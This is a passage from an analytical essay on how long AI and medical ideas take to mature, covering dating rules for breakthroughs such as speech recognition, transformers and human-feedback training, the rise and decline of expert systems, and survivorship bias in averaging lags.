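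The *Wall Street Journal* recordings in the table were of people reading sentences aloud, not speaking spontaneously. Machines made far fewer errors on read speech. In one experiment that Lippmann describes, people held a conversation and then read out a transcript of it. The machine's error rate was 52.6% on the conversation and 28.8% on the reading. But even on *Wall Street Journal* sentences read aloud, three leading systems averaged 12.6% errors, against 2.6% for native listeners.

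The dataset's date is also slightly too early. Pallett (1992) wrote in *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* that the collection had been planned within the past year, so 1992 is a more likely date than 1991 for when other researchers could use the dataset.

A serious claim to human-level recognition of conversation came 22 years after the date in the table. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Microsoft researchers compared their system with professional transcribers on the same recordings. The professionals had error rates of 5.9% on calls between strangers and 11.3% on calls between friends and relatives. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports that the system's rates were 5.8% and 11%.

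A group at IBM then made its own human transcriptions and disagreed. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) concluded that parity was attainable for the strangers' calls, "although not achieved yet", but "a distant dream" for the other calls.

The two groups disagreed more about human error rates than about machine error rates. The only reference for scoring a transcript of a conversation is another transcript made by a person, and careful transcribers make fewer mistakes than hurried ones. The Microsoft paper cites error rates, on other recordings, of 4.1 to 4.5% for extremely careful transcription and 9.6% for quick transcription. By those figures, a machine with a 5.8% error rate is more accurate than a hurried professional but less accurate than a careful one, so the date we give for its maturity depends on which of them we compare it with.

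If we move the speech breakthrough from 1994 to 2016 and leave the other five rows alone, the mean algorithm lag rises from 18 years to 22. The dataset mean could change proportionally more. Switchboard, the standard collection of calls between strangers, dates from 1992. Using that date would make the speech dataset lag 24 years instead of 3 and roughly double the mean, from under 3 years to about 6. A 24-year lag is probably too high, because later collections supplied much of the speech that the 2016 system learned from.

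### Dating the algorithms by one rule

Wissner-Gross did not give a dating rule, and his dates do not follow a consistent one. For chess, he dated the idea from a refinement of alpha-beta search rather than from the original. For Q-learning, he used a 1992 journal article, although Christopher Watkins had described the method in his 1989 thesis.

His date for hidden Markov models, 1984, falls late in their history. Lawrence Rabiner, who helped develop them at Bell Labs, recounts this history in *First-Hand:The Hidden Markov Model*. Leonard Baum and his colleagues developed the theory in the late 1960s, starting with *Statistical Inference for Probabilistic Functions of Finite State Markov Chains* (Baum and Petrie, 1966). Jim Baker applied it to speech in the 1970s, but the early models could handle only a fixed set of distinct sounds, whereas real speech varies continuously. Few people outside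 two research groups used them. In the mid-1980s Bell Labs published versions that could handle continuous variation, and by the early 1990s hidden Markov models were the preferred method.

We can recalculate the whole column using a consistent rule, such as dating each idea from its first statement or from the version that the successful system ran. The maturity dates below are Wissner-Gross's own, including 1994 for speech, so that only the origin dates change.

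| Advance | First statement | Lag | Version used | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 1994 | Baum and Petrie, 1966 | 28 | Continuous hidden Markov models, 1985 | 9 |
| Chess, 1997 | Alpha-beta search, 1958 | 39 | NegaScout, 1983 | 14 |
| Translation, 2005 | Weaver's memo, 1949 | 56 | Phrase-based translation, 1999 | 6 |
| *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 1991 | 20 | Watson's overall design, 2007 | 4 |
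| Object classification, 2014 | Neocognitron, 1980 | 34 | GoogLeNet's design, 2014 | 0 |
| Atari, 2015 | Watkins's thesis, 1989 | 26 | Deep Q-network, 2013 | 2 |
| Mean | | 33.8 | | 5.8 |

Some of these dates could change again. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon used a form of alpha-beta in a chess program they described in 1958, but John McCarthy said he had proposed the method in 1956. The first-statement column still lists 1991 for Watson only because a combination of 100 techniques has no first statement.

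The same six breakthroughs have a mean lag of 34, 18 or 6 years, depending on the dating rule. Averaging does not cancel the errors, because a dating rule shifts all six lags in the same direction.

Both extreme figures have weaknesses. In a 1949 memo, Warren Weaver suggested treating a foreign text as English in code and deciphering it with statistics, but he gave no algorithm that anyone could have run. Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron had the repeated pattern detectors of a convolutional network but did not learn by backpropagation. At the other extreme, a record-breaking system is nearly always new in some respect, so describing what it used narrowly enough reduces its lag to zero, as with GoogLeNet. Wissner-Gross's eighteen years is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on how far back he chose to look in each case.

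He was also stricter with datasets than with algorithms. He dated Watson's documents to 2010, when they were last updated, although Wikipedia had been online since 2001 and Project Gutenberg, another source, was far older. He gave Google's text a lag of zero because Google collected it in the year of the breakthrough. These dates are for the version used, while most of the algorithm dates are for an ancestor. If we use the version dates for both, the algorithms are on average about twice as old as the datasets, compared with almost seven times as old in the original table.

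### The transformer and human feedback

Better records have not made recent ideas much easier to date. Astral Codex Ten counts five years from the invention of the transformer in 2017 to ChatGPT. But in 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had already built a translation network that used attention, the transformer's central operation. For each word of the translation it produced, the network weighted all the words of the source sentence by their relevance. The transformer kept attention and dropped the part of earlier networks that processed a sentence one word at a time. Counting from 2014 gives a lag of eight years.

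Jürgen Schmidhuber puts the origin in 1991, for a lag of 31 years. His case rests on a piece of algebra. A transformer turns each word into three lists of numbers, a query q, a key k and a value v. To update a word, it multiplies that word's query by the key of each word it can draw on, which gives a score for each, and then adds up the values in proportion to the scores. With the scores left as they are, the result is:

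(q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + (q·k₃)v₃ + …

We can get the same result by first combining every value with its key in a single grid of weights, W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …, and then multiplying W by q. In 1991 Schmidhuber described a network that built up a grid of "fast weights" in this way as it read its input.

The algebra is correct, but ordinary transformers rescale the scores so that they are positive and add up to one. This sharpens the focus on the best matches and prevents the shortcut through W. The 2017 transformer built on the 2014 work, and the equivalence with fast weights became widely known only after Schmidhuber and two colleagues published it in 2021. It is fair to date the first closely related mechanism to 1991, but 2014 is a better starting date for the development that led to ChatGPT.

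Learning from human feedback turned language models into usable chatbots. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the main model is trained to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. Two recent lists date the method to 2022. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* says that OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper was the first to propose it, adding "to my knowledge". Astral Codex Ten's list also gives 2022, but it puts human feedback and chatbots on one line, so the date may be for the chatbot product.

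Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published the method for deep networks in June 2017. They asked people to choose between pairs of short video clips and used the choices to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. Counted from 2017, the lag to ChatGPT is five years instead of zero. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had trained simpler programs on human ratings as early as 2008, and counting from then would make the lag fourteen years.

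Freethink itself also gives a much earlier date, tracing the kind of learning used with human feedback to methods from 1992. It argues that the mechanisms behind all the recent breakthroughs existed by the 1990s. A reader could therefore take a lag of zero or of thirty years from the same article. The two dates do not contradict each other, since one is for a general technique and the other for a particular use of it, but averaging them would make no sense.

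### Seventeen years in medicine

Medical researchers have studied lags for longer, and they have records of trials, approvals and treatment guidelines with no equivalent in AI. They often cite an average of 17 years for research to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question*, reviewed 23 papers that measured lags in health research and found few of them comparable.

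Three of the estimates came to 17 years, which looks like strong confirmation until one checks what each author measured:

- Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren went from original research to use in practice. They did not follow any treatment the whole way, but added together lags from separate studies of separate stages. One of those stages had an estimate of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for that range makes the total 17 to 23.
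- Jonathan Grant and two colleagues studied advances in the care of newborn babies. They traced citations back through four generations of papers, which took from 13 years for artificial surfactant (a substance that helps premature babies breathe) to 21 for intravenous feeding. The other three advances took 17. The whole interval runs from one publication to another, and it need not include the year when doctors started using the treatment.
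- Katharina Wratschko gave a range of 10 to 17 years for the time from discovering a drug to selling it, so here 17 was the upper limit.

The reviewers wondered whether the agreement was a coincidence. They suggested that longer lags are difficult to measure from citation indexes, other records and people's memories, which limits how long the estimates can be and makes the averages more similar. When researchers looked further back, they sometimes found much longer lags. One study in the review traced the electrocardiogram back 306 years.

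Picking a single endpoint is hard even with good records. Several studies measured the lag up to the publication of a guideline, but doctors may ignore a guideline for years, or may have adopted the treatment before the guideline came out. Doctors gave heart attack patients lidocaine as a preventive drug for 25 years without evidence that it worked, so a lag from evidence to practice has no meaning in that case.

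Uncertainty about the lag affects funding decisions because the estimated return on research depends on it. Grant and Steven Wooding had worked on an economic study of British research on heart disease, which estimated that the health benefits alone gave an annual return of 9%, assuming a lag of 17 years. The estimate was 13% with a lag of 10 years and 6% with a lag of 25 years.

### Hindsight and TRACES

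In the 1960s, two American studies of the value of basic research reached opposite conclusions, largely because they covered different periods. The Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight, in which teams of scientists and engineers examined about twenty weapons systems and identified roughly 700 pieces of research and development that had contributed to them. The teams looked back about twenty years, to the end of the Second World War. They classed 91% of the contributions as technology and 9% as science. Basic research with no practical aim made up only 0.3% of the total.

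The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, then paid for a study called TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science), published in 1968. Its researchers traced the history of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope, back fifty years or more. They classed about 70% of the roughly 340 key events as research that was not aimed at any practical goal. This research was most frequent between twenty and thirty years before the innovation, just before the period the Hindsight teams had examined.

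The two studies differed in more than the period they covered. Weapons may depend less on recent basic science than contraceptives do, the two groups defined their events differently, and each study's findings favored its sponsor's budget. But a twenty-year limit would have removed much of the basic research from TRACES, regardless of what its researchers believed.

The same limits would change the history of backpropagation. A search going back twenty years from the 2012 ImageNet result would stop at 1992 and miss even the *Nature* paper. Going back fifty years, to 1962, would include Linnainmaa, Werbos and Rumelhart but miss Kelley by two years.

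## Were expert systems a dead end?

The technologies compared so far all succeeded. Expert systems are harder to classify, because companies began using them about 15 years after researchers started work on the first one, then dropped most of them within another dozen years.

### How an expert system works

An expert system stores specialists' if-then rules separately from its inference engine, a general-purpose program that applies the rules to the facts of a case. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford removed the medical rules from MYCIN, their program for diagnosing blood infections. The empty "shell" that remained, called EMYCIN, could run rules about other subjects.

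Under one of MYCIN's rules, if a bacterium is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard violet stain), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, with a certainty of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. Certainties run from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true).

MYCIN works backwards from a question. To identify an organism, it looks for rules that end in an identification, finds this one, and checks its three conditions by using other rules or asking the doctor. If all three hold, MYCIN gives *Bacteroides* a certainty of 0.6. Suppose a second rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.4. Adding the two would give complete certainty, which is too much, so MYCIN adds 40% of the difference between 0.6 and 1: 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76.

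XCON, originally called R1, worked forwards from the facts. It checked customers' orders for VAX computers, made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), added any missing parts, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. *The Formative Years*, John McDermott's 1981 article about building the program, gives one of its rules in English. The rule has eight conditions. Roughly, it applies when the program is fitting circuit boards into slots, has chosen a board of a particular type, has found enough free slots for it, and has not yet given it any panel space. The program then turns to checking the panel. Each rule changes the program's list of facts, so different rules apply at the next step. A typical order took about 1,000 steps.

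### From DENDRAL to XCON

Histories of expert systems usually start with DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and others began at Stanford in 1965. It worked out the likely structure of a chemical compound from its formula and its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments the molecule breaks into. MYCIN, which recommended medical treatments, followed in the early 1970s. In one test, eight specialists judged treatment plans without knowing which came from the program. They found 65% of MYCIN's plans acceptable, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for each of five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Even so, doctors never used MYCIN in routine care.

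XCON did go into routine use. DEC had already failed several times to automate the job with conventional software when McDermott first visited in December 1978. By the following April he had a prototype with about 250 rules that could handle simple orders. By September it had about 750, and he was surprised that the special cases had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. That autumn six experts checked the program's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC began to use it regularly in January 1980. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98%, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

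The lag from DENDRAL to XCON is 15 years, shorter than four of the six lags in Wissner-Gross's table. The starting date is fairly certain. *A Natural History of Expert Systems* (1989) does not settle which expert system came first, but one rival, the algebra program MACSYMA, grew out of work in the late 1960s. Choosing it would change the starting date by only a few years.

The maturity date is less certain. Butler Cox (1987), a British consultancy, told its clients that four years earlier only pioneering companies should have attempted expert systems, but that many business sectors now used them. A maturity date of 1987 gives a lag of 22 years. But McDermott went from his first visit to a program in regular use in only 13 months, so dating the technology from the version that succeeded would give a lag of about one year.

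### What happened to the first wave

The best evidence on how long these systems lasted comes from *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995). Gill took a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications, tracked down a large share of the systems by telephone, and collected detailed information on each. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, but about a third were still thriving.

Gill then looked for the causes and found that technical performance and cost did not explain the short lives of many of these systems. The main causes were managerial:

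- Users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep the people who had developed it.
- Nobody managed the change from building the system to maintaining it.
- The company's priorities shifted.

The study's strength is that Gill's list dates from 1987, before anyone knew which systems would last. But the list was of systems that companies had already reported as successes, so it left out projects that failed before reaching commercial use. The share of all expert system projects that lasted was therefore probably well below a third. Companies retire ordinary software too, though, and a system that is switched off after doing its job for years has not necessarily failed.

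Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok (2002), in *Death of an expert system*, describe a case that fits Gill's explanation closely. Mary Kay Cosmetics had a system of just over 40 rules for choosing packaging that would not react with the product inside. Graduate students built the production version for $11,000. It cut about four weeks from the packaging decision, and none of the products developed with it had a reported design flaw. The packaging team eventually met only to approve the system's recommendations. Then the director who had championed the system left. The company had not trained anyone to change the rules, so when the team needed new ones, it could not add them and went back to deciding in meetings.

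Other accounts give more weight to the technology's weaknesses. Senator (2026) writes in *Implications for AI Research* that expert systems were unreliable at the edges of their knowledge, could not learn, and cost a lot to maintain. Few other companies could afford to maintain them the way DEC did. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it over $40 million a year, but by 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, as Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* recounts.

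In a comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, a reader who helped move XCON from the university to DEC wrote that new rules often sent the program into an endless loop, and that finding the cause took hours. This may explain why XCON needed so many people. The developers ended up forcing the rules to run in a fixed order, which defeated much of the point of having an engine choose between them.

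These explanations overlap more than they seem to. "Inability to retain developers" can be a management problem, as it was at Mary Kay, where keeping 40 rules up to date would have been cheap. But a program that only scarce specialists can safely change has a technical flaw, even if the company sees it as a staffing problem. Gill's evidence makes it hard to argue that most of the systems didn't work, but it is weaker support for the claim that the technology was sound and managers wasted it.

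### The 440 systems in print

A year after Gill's study, *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* gave a much more positive account, based on publications. It found records of 440 expert systems in use and called them "indispensable tools for effective management". The years it covers include the five in which most of the systems Gill studied disappeared.

The two results are compatible. Developers tend to publish a paper when a system starts working but rarely when it is switched off, so a survey of publications usually still counts systems that have been abandoned. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, point out that published descriptions usually cover prototypes or systems that have been in use for only a short time. If the 440 systems survived at the same rate as Gill's, fewer than 150 would still have been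 running five years later.

The survey also missed many systems, because most companies never published anything about theirs. A trade newsletter, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (1990), estimated that several hundred medium-sized and large systems were working, along with several thousand small ones. So 440 was probably an undercount, and it probably also made the systems' future look too promising.

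The newsletter called its methods "less than scientific", but it described the market in detail. It reported that companies using expert systems were increasingly confident, while several companies that sold the tools had gone out of business. It predicted that 1991 and 1992 would be even better than 1990. Gill's first-wave systems were going out of use in the same period. A company can build new systems while dropping old ones, so both accounts could be true.

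The most negative evidence comes from surveying organisations instead of systems. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, published in 1997, reported that UK organisations made very little use of expert systems, often only for routine work. Such a survey includes companies that never tried the technology, which a catalogue or a search of publications leaves out.

### Three kinds of dead end

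People call a technology a dead end for at least three different reasons:

1. Nobody ever deployed it.
2. People deployed it and then dropped it.
3. It became part of ordinary software, and people stopped thinking of it as a separate technology.

The first describes MYCIN but not expert systems in general. The second describes most of the systems Gill traced and much of the industry that supplied them. Gill notes that the market was once predicted to reach $4 billion but turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller. Senator finds that none of the four best-known vendors, Teknowledge, Inference, Carnegie Group and Intellicorp, still exists.

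All three outcomes can occur within one company. Nurminen and colleagues helped to develop expert systems at Nokia and described what had happened to the eight most influential ones by 2002:

| System | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing boiler plants | Became another company's product |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Its graphical interface survived in another program |
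| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Became another company's product |
| CabCon | Designing cables | Mainly experimental use, until 1996 |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Wide use until about 1997 |
| DMG | Diagnosing faults in radio links | In use until about 1992 |
| DXLib | Finding technical documents | Still in use |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans | Probably still in use at a Finnish bank |

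This is a better record than Gill found, as we would expect from a list of a research group's most successful work. Some of the systems also lasted even though the expertise in them was dropped or little used. RFT's developers tried to collect design rules from experienced engineers, but keeping the rules up to date was too difficult, and only the interface lasted. Nokia Planner included automatic scheduling, but most users preferred to move tasks by hand. A follow-up study that checked only whether each product still existed would count both as survivors.

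The third kind of dead end best fits the technique itself. Software Memories describes the essential technology of expert systems as what people now call a rules engine. A bank can use one to keep its lending rules separate from the rest of its software, so it can change them without rewriting the program. Neuron Data, whose software ran the Mary Kay system, later developed a rules engine called Blaze Advisor, and the business eventually became part of Fair Isaac, the credit-scoring company now called FICO. Senator adds that Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products.

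Some current software also descends from expert systems. XCON's rules were written in OPS, a language created by Charles Forgy, who also invented the Rete algorithm, an efficient way to find which of many rules match the current facts. Drools, a popular open-source rules engine, uses a descendant of Rete. The number of rules engines in use today is hard to estimate, partly because companies that run them rarely call them expert systems.

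Expert systems characteristically separated the rules from the engine that chooses between them, and rules engines kept that separation. But if-then statements are as old as programming, so not every one should count as a success for expert systems, and a sceptic could object that crediting expert systems with every automated lending decision is too generous.

The ambition to match a specialist's judgement by writing down what the specialist knows mostly did not survive. Many of the rules in a rules engine are company policies or legal requirements that someone had already written down. MATIAS, for example, took most of its few thousand rules from documents about loan policies and regulations. Harmon (2017), who had edited the optimistic newsletter of 1990, says in *Where In the World Are Rules-Based Expert Systems* that most AI researchers had turned away from rules by the end of the 1980s,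 looking for approaches that could learn.

Some work on the original ambition continues, notably on Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s to write down everyday common sense. Cyc has grown to 30 million rules, and a private company still develops and licenses it. But hand-written rules are close to an abandoned idea as a way to build AI with expert judgement, meaning one on which work has largely stopped without lasting use. They did mature as a way to organise business software, and are still used for that.

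### Neural networks were abandoned too

In 1975 neural networks looked more like a dead end than expert systems do now. Senator writes that researchers largely abandoned perceptrons after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that these networks could not compute certain simple functions. One was XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The proof applied only to networks without hidden layers, but there was then no generally accepted way to train networks that had them.

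Textbooks show how completely the field had rejected neural networks. Communications of the ACM notes that Patrick Winston's leading 1977 AI textbook did not mention them, although Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision, the two areas they would later dominate. In 1983, the year after David Rumelhart found backpropagation, Elaine Rich gave two sentences of her textbook to attempts to build learning programs from random networks, and wrote that "none of them have met with any degree of success".

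The 1986 *Nature* paper helped revive neural networks, but by the late 1990s many researchers had moved on to other methods, especially support vector machines, which were easier to train and analyse. Patrice Simard and two colleagues at Microsoft recalled in 2003 that the organisers of the field's main conference had pointed out in 2000 that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. By 2000, banks had been using neural networks to read cheques for four years. The second revival came with the ImageNet result of 2012. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* says that the cheap computers that replaced expert systems gave neural network researchers the computing power they needed.

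Someone making a list of abandoned AI ideas in 1975, 1983 or 2000 would have had good reasons to include neural networks. The label "abandoned" is therefore provisional and needs a date, such as "abandoned as of 1983". The same applies to hand-written rules as a route to expert-level AI, although there is little sign of a revival. The return of neural networks does not show that abandoned ideas often come back, since we remember neural networks partly because they did.

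### Adding expert systems to a list of lags

Expert systems had a first commercial use, so someone compiling AI lags could include them without noticing that most of their early users gave them up. The six breakthroughs in the previous section had a mean lag of 33.8 years, dated from their first statements. Adding expert systems, with a lag of 15 years from DENDRAL to XCON, lowers the mean to 31.1, so AI ideas would appear to mature almost three years faster.

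Leaving expert systems out would also hide this history, because it would remove a technology that reached the market quickly and then lost most of its early users. A more informative entry would keep the 15-year lag and record separately that about a third of a group of commercial systems from 1987 were thriving in 1992, and that the technique survived in rules engines. The average would still fall to 31.1 years, but readers could see that one of the seven lags did not end in lasting success for most users.

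## What happens to the average when only successes are counted?

Expert systems at least reached a first commercial use, so their lag can be measured. An average of lags leaves out every idea that never reached commercial use. A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter.

### Ten ideas over fifty years

Suppose researchers propose ten ideas in the same year, and someone tracks all ten for 50 years. One idea matures in year 10 and another in year 30. Researchers abandon four in year 15 and three more in year 25. The last is still pending at the end.

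| Years since the proposals | Matured | Abandoned | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 30 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

A historian who starts from working technology will find two lags, 10 years and 30 years, and will correctly report an average of 20. Readers will probably misread this as the time a new idea needs, although by year 20 only one of the ten ideas had matured and researchers had already given up on four. The ten ideas have no median lag, because fewer than half matured.

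Failures have no effect on the average. If the researchers had proposed another ninety ideas that failed, the average lag would still be 20 years, but only one idea in a hundred would have matured by year 20.

The chance that an idea matures within t years of its origin is a product of two numbers:

P(t) = p × F(t)

Here p is the share of ideas that ever mature, and F(t) is the share of those that mature within t years. If the pending idea never matures, p is 0.2. One of the two successes matured within 20 years, so F(20) is 0.5, and P(20) is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. We can estimate F from a list of lags for successful ideas, but we can't estimate p from it.

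The pending idea makes both p and F(20) uncertain, but not their product, P(20). If the idea matures in year 60, p rises to 0.3 and F(20) falls to one third, so P(20) is still 0.1, but the average lag rises from 20 years to 33. "One in ten by year 20" is a more stable figure than an average lag because nothing that happens after year 20 can change it.

The example also shows why an old pending idea isn't necessarily about to succeed. Going by the average lag, all five ideas still pending at year 20 were due to mature. Only one did in the next ten years, while researchers abandoned three and the other was still pending at year 50. But the one-in-ten chance applies to an idea picked in advance. Someone who needed any one of the ten to work would have waited only ten years.

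### Following 101 medical findings forward

Medical researchers have measured both parts of the formula, but rarely in the same study. A group led by Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis at the University of Ioannina in Greece published one study of each part, five years apart.

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) follows a cohort, a group of ideas chosen at a past date and tracked whether or not they succeeded. The researchers searched six major journals from 1979 to 1983, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, for laboratory findings whose authors clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They found 101 and checked what had happened to each by October 2002. The main test was whether anyone had published a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients receive the treatment.

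| Stage reached by October 2002 | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Promising finding published | 101 | 100% |
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% |
| Licensed for use in patients | 5 | 5% |
| Widely used | 1 | 1% |

The last figure comes from Ioannidis (2006), one of the researchers, in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*. The one big success was ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs, according to Crowley, a commentator quoted in *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*

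The success rate depends on what counts as an idea. Crowley counted all of the roughly 25,000 articles the group had searched to find its 101, which put the rate at 1 in 25,000, or 0.004%. This seems too harsh, since most of those articles never promised a treatment and so shouldn't count as failures. But 5% is probably too generous for medical ideas in general, because the 101 findings came from leading journals and their authors were unusually confident.

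The study's strength is that it took its sample from journals published in 1979–83 instead of picking findings that later became famous. Its main weakness is that it stopped after 19 to 23 years, so a treatment that took 30 years would count as a failure, or at best as pending. Backpropagation would also have missed the cut-off if we count the 26 years from Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis to the cheque readers of 1996.

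Some evidence suggests that late successes were rare. Findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to lead to one afterwards. But the follow-up lasted only about two decades, too short to detect a revival in the fourth decade. Five licensed treatments are also too few to estimate reliably how long success usually takes.

The chance of success also varied a great deal between findings. Findings with an author in industry reached human trials about eight times as fast as others, although the uncertainty ranged from three to nineteen times. Ioannidis suggests in *Materializing research promises* that this is because companies mostly develop research they were involved in from the beginning. Someone who knows where an idea came from can therefore estimate its chance of success better than by applying the overall 5%.

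### Working back from 32 famous treatments

The group's 2008 study, *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions*, worked backward from successes to their origins. According to *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), the researchers looked for treatments claimed to be effective in a paper published between 1990 and 2004 with at least 1,000 citations, and found 32. For each, they counted the years from the first description of the substance or technique to the highly cited paper.

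The median lag was 24 years, and the middle half ran from 14 to 44. The cancer surgeon David Gorski, who quotes the results on Science-Based Medicine, reports that dating each treatment from the first member of its wider class raised the median to 27 years.

The maturity date causes more trouble than the origin date here, because a famous paper can be wrong. Later research wholly or partly contradicted some of the 32 claims, and those treatments had a median lag of 44 years, against 17 for the rest. This 17-year figure measures a different interval from the others in the medical literature. Vitamin E, for example, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s mistakenly credited it with implausibly large survival benefits. Seventeen years is a better estimate than 24 of how long treatments take to mature, and the difference comes entirely from removing successes that didn't hold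 up.

Selecting treatments by fame also excluded many that worked. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* points out that the list omits bone marrow transplants and the important antibody treatments for cancer. It suggests that a threshold of 1,000 citations may favour treatments for common or high-profile diseases, since more researchers write about them.

The researchers could not have estimated the probability of success, p, even from a perfect list of successes. They began with 32 treatments that already had a famous paper, so p was 1 in their sample by construction. They could estimate how the lags of successful treatments were distributed, which was not possible with the 2003 cohort because it was too small and its follow-up too short.

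*Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* notes both that about a quarter of the promising findings led to a trial within 20 years and that, "when translation occurs", it takes a median of 24 years. That condition is easy to leave out when quoting only the 24-year median.

The 5% of findings with a licence after about 20 years is an estimate of P(20), not of p, the share that eventually succeed. If about half of all successes take longer than 20 years, as the 24-year median suggests, then F(20) is a little under 0.5 and p is 5% divided by 0.5, or roughly 10%. But the 5% and the 24-year median come from studies that measured different intervals. The 2003 study measured the time from scientists' promise of a treatment to a licence. The 2008 study measured the time from the first description of a substance to a famous paper, and that description may have come long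 before anyone thought of treating patients with the substance. Since findings that went untested for a decade rarely succeeded later, the eventual share is probably closer to 5% than to 10%.

### Success rates and lags in one sample

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this mismatch by taking both numbers from the same therapies. It collected 367 therapies for 54 diseases from existing reviews. Of the 281 therapies first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, half had reached some kind of human study, 40% had reached a randomised trial, and 5% had regulatory approval.

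Among therapies that won approval, the median lag from the first animal study was ten years. If 5% of therapies succeed and half of those take ten years or less, the chance of approval within ten years is about 2.5%. Someone who saw only the median might expect a promising result in mice to become a medicine in about a decade. Ineichen and colleagues could not calculate a median for all the therapies, because fewer than half had even reached a human study. The ten invented ideas had no median for the same reason.

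These figures are rough. Only 14 of the 367 therapies had been approved, and the longest lag among them was 34 years. The therapies also came from reviews about whether animal results carry over to people, and scientists may write such reviews more often in fields where something has already worked, which would make 5% too high. The approval rate varied widely by disease. None of the 16 therapies for mental health disorders had been approved, compared with 1% of 166 for circulatory diseases (including stroke) and 20% of 15 for cancer.

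Origin dates were a problem here too. For 49 therapies, the first animal experiment came after the first human trial, so their lags are negative when counted from the animal experiment.

*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,257 small-animal studies of treatments for acute injuries, published between 1990 and 2010. One study in five led to a human trial. Of the 83 drugs with enough clinical information to classify, only three (3.6%) were new drugs that regulators approved for the injury they had been tested on in animals.

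Entwistle and colleagues call 3.6% the true success rate for new therapies, and say it is probably an upper bound because negative results often go unpublished. A stronger reason to think it too high is that all 83 drugs came from the one-fifth of studies that had led to human trials. Although the study was designed to count failures, its denominator leaves out drugs that never got that far, which may be most of the failures.

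The success rate depends even more on what counts as success. Another 29 of the 83 drugs were approved for some other condition, and four were approved for the tested injury but had complicating factors, such as belonging to an already established class of drugs. Counting every approval as a success gives a rate of 36 out of 83, or 43%. Expert systems are similarly hard to classify because they largely failed as substitutes for specialists but survived as rules engines.

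The length of follow-up can also change the result. *Animal to human translation* describes a study by Lindl and colleagues that followed 51 applications to experiment on animals and found very little benefit to patients. The study covered only ten years, which may be too short for a new treatment. In the invented example, ten years of follow-up would have caught only one of the two successes.

Abandonment is harder to date than the invented example suggests. Ioannidis observes that some lines of medical research carry on with their own societies, meetings and journals long after outsiders have lost interest, and that nobody bothers to refute them. He calls this "gradual fossilization". A researcher tracking such an idea might be unsure for decades whether to count it as pending or abandoned.

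### Fifty years from concept to mass market

Outside medicine, researchers have mostly worked back from successes. Golder, Shacham and Mitra (2009), in *Innovations' Origins*, traced 29 radical innovations and found that it took at least 50 years on average to get from the first concept to mass-market sales. They criticised earlier research for studying only what happens after a product goes on sale, and divided the period before mass-market sales into four stages: conceptualisation, gestation, early incubation and late incubation. Each stage tended to last longer when different companies led development at its beginning and end.

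All 29 innovations reached the mass market because the sample included only those that did. The average is good evidence that major products can have very long histories, and it would be a mistake to measure those histories from the first sale. But we can't conclude that a radical idea will probably reach the mass market within 50 years. We also can't conclude that 50 years is the typical lifespan of a radical idea, since many may have been abandoned in the first stage without leaving much of a record.

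Golder and colleagues did find many failures among companies. Of the firms that were first to commercialise one of these innovations, 76% failed to launch it in the broader market, and someone else then succeeded with it. The average lag counts these cases as successes because it tracks the innovation, though an investor in the first company would have seen a failure.

Energy research has a similar gap. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) found that energy technologies took between 20 and almost 70 years to get from invention to widespread deployment. This range is useful for judging how soon a new technology could reduce emissions if it works. Judging whether it will work would require a sample that also includes technologies that were never widely deployed.

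### Ideas that caught on within months

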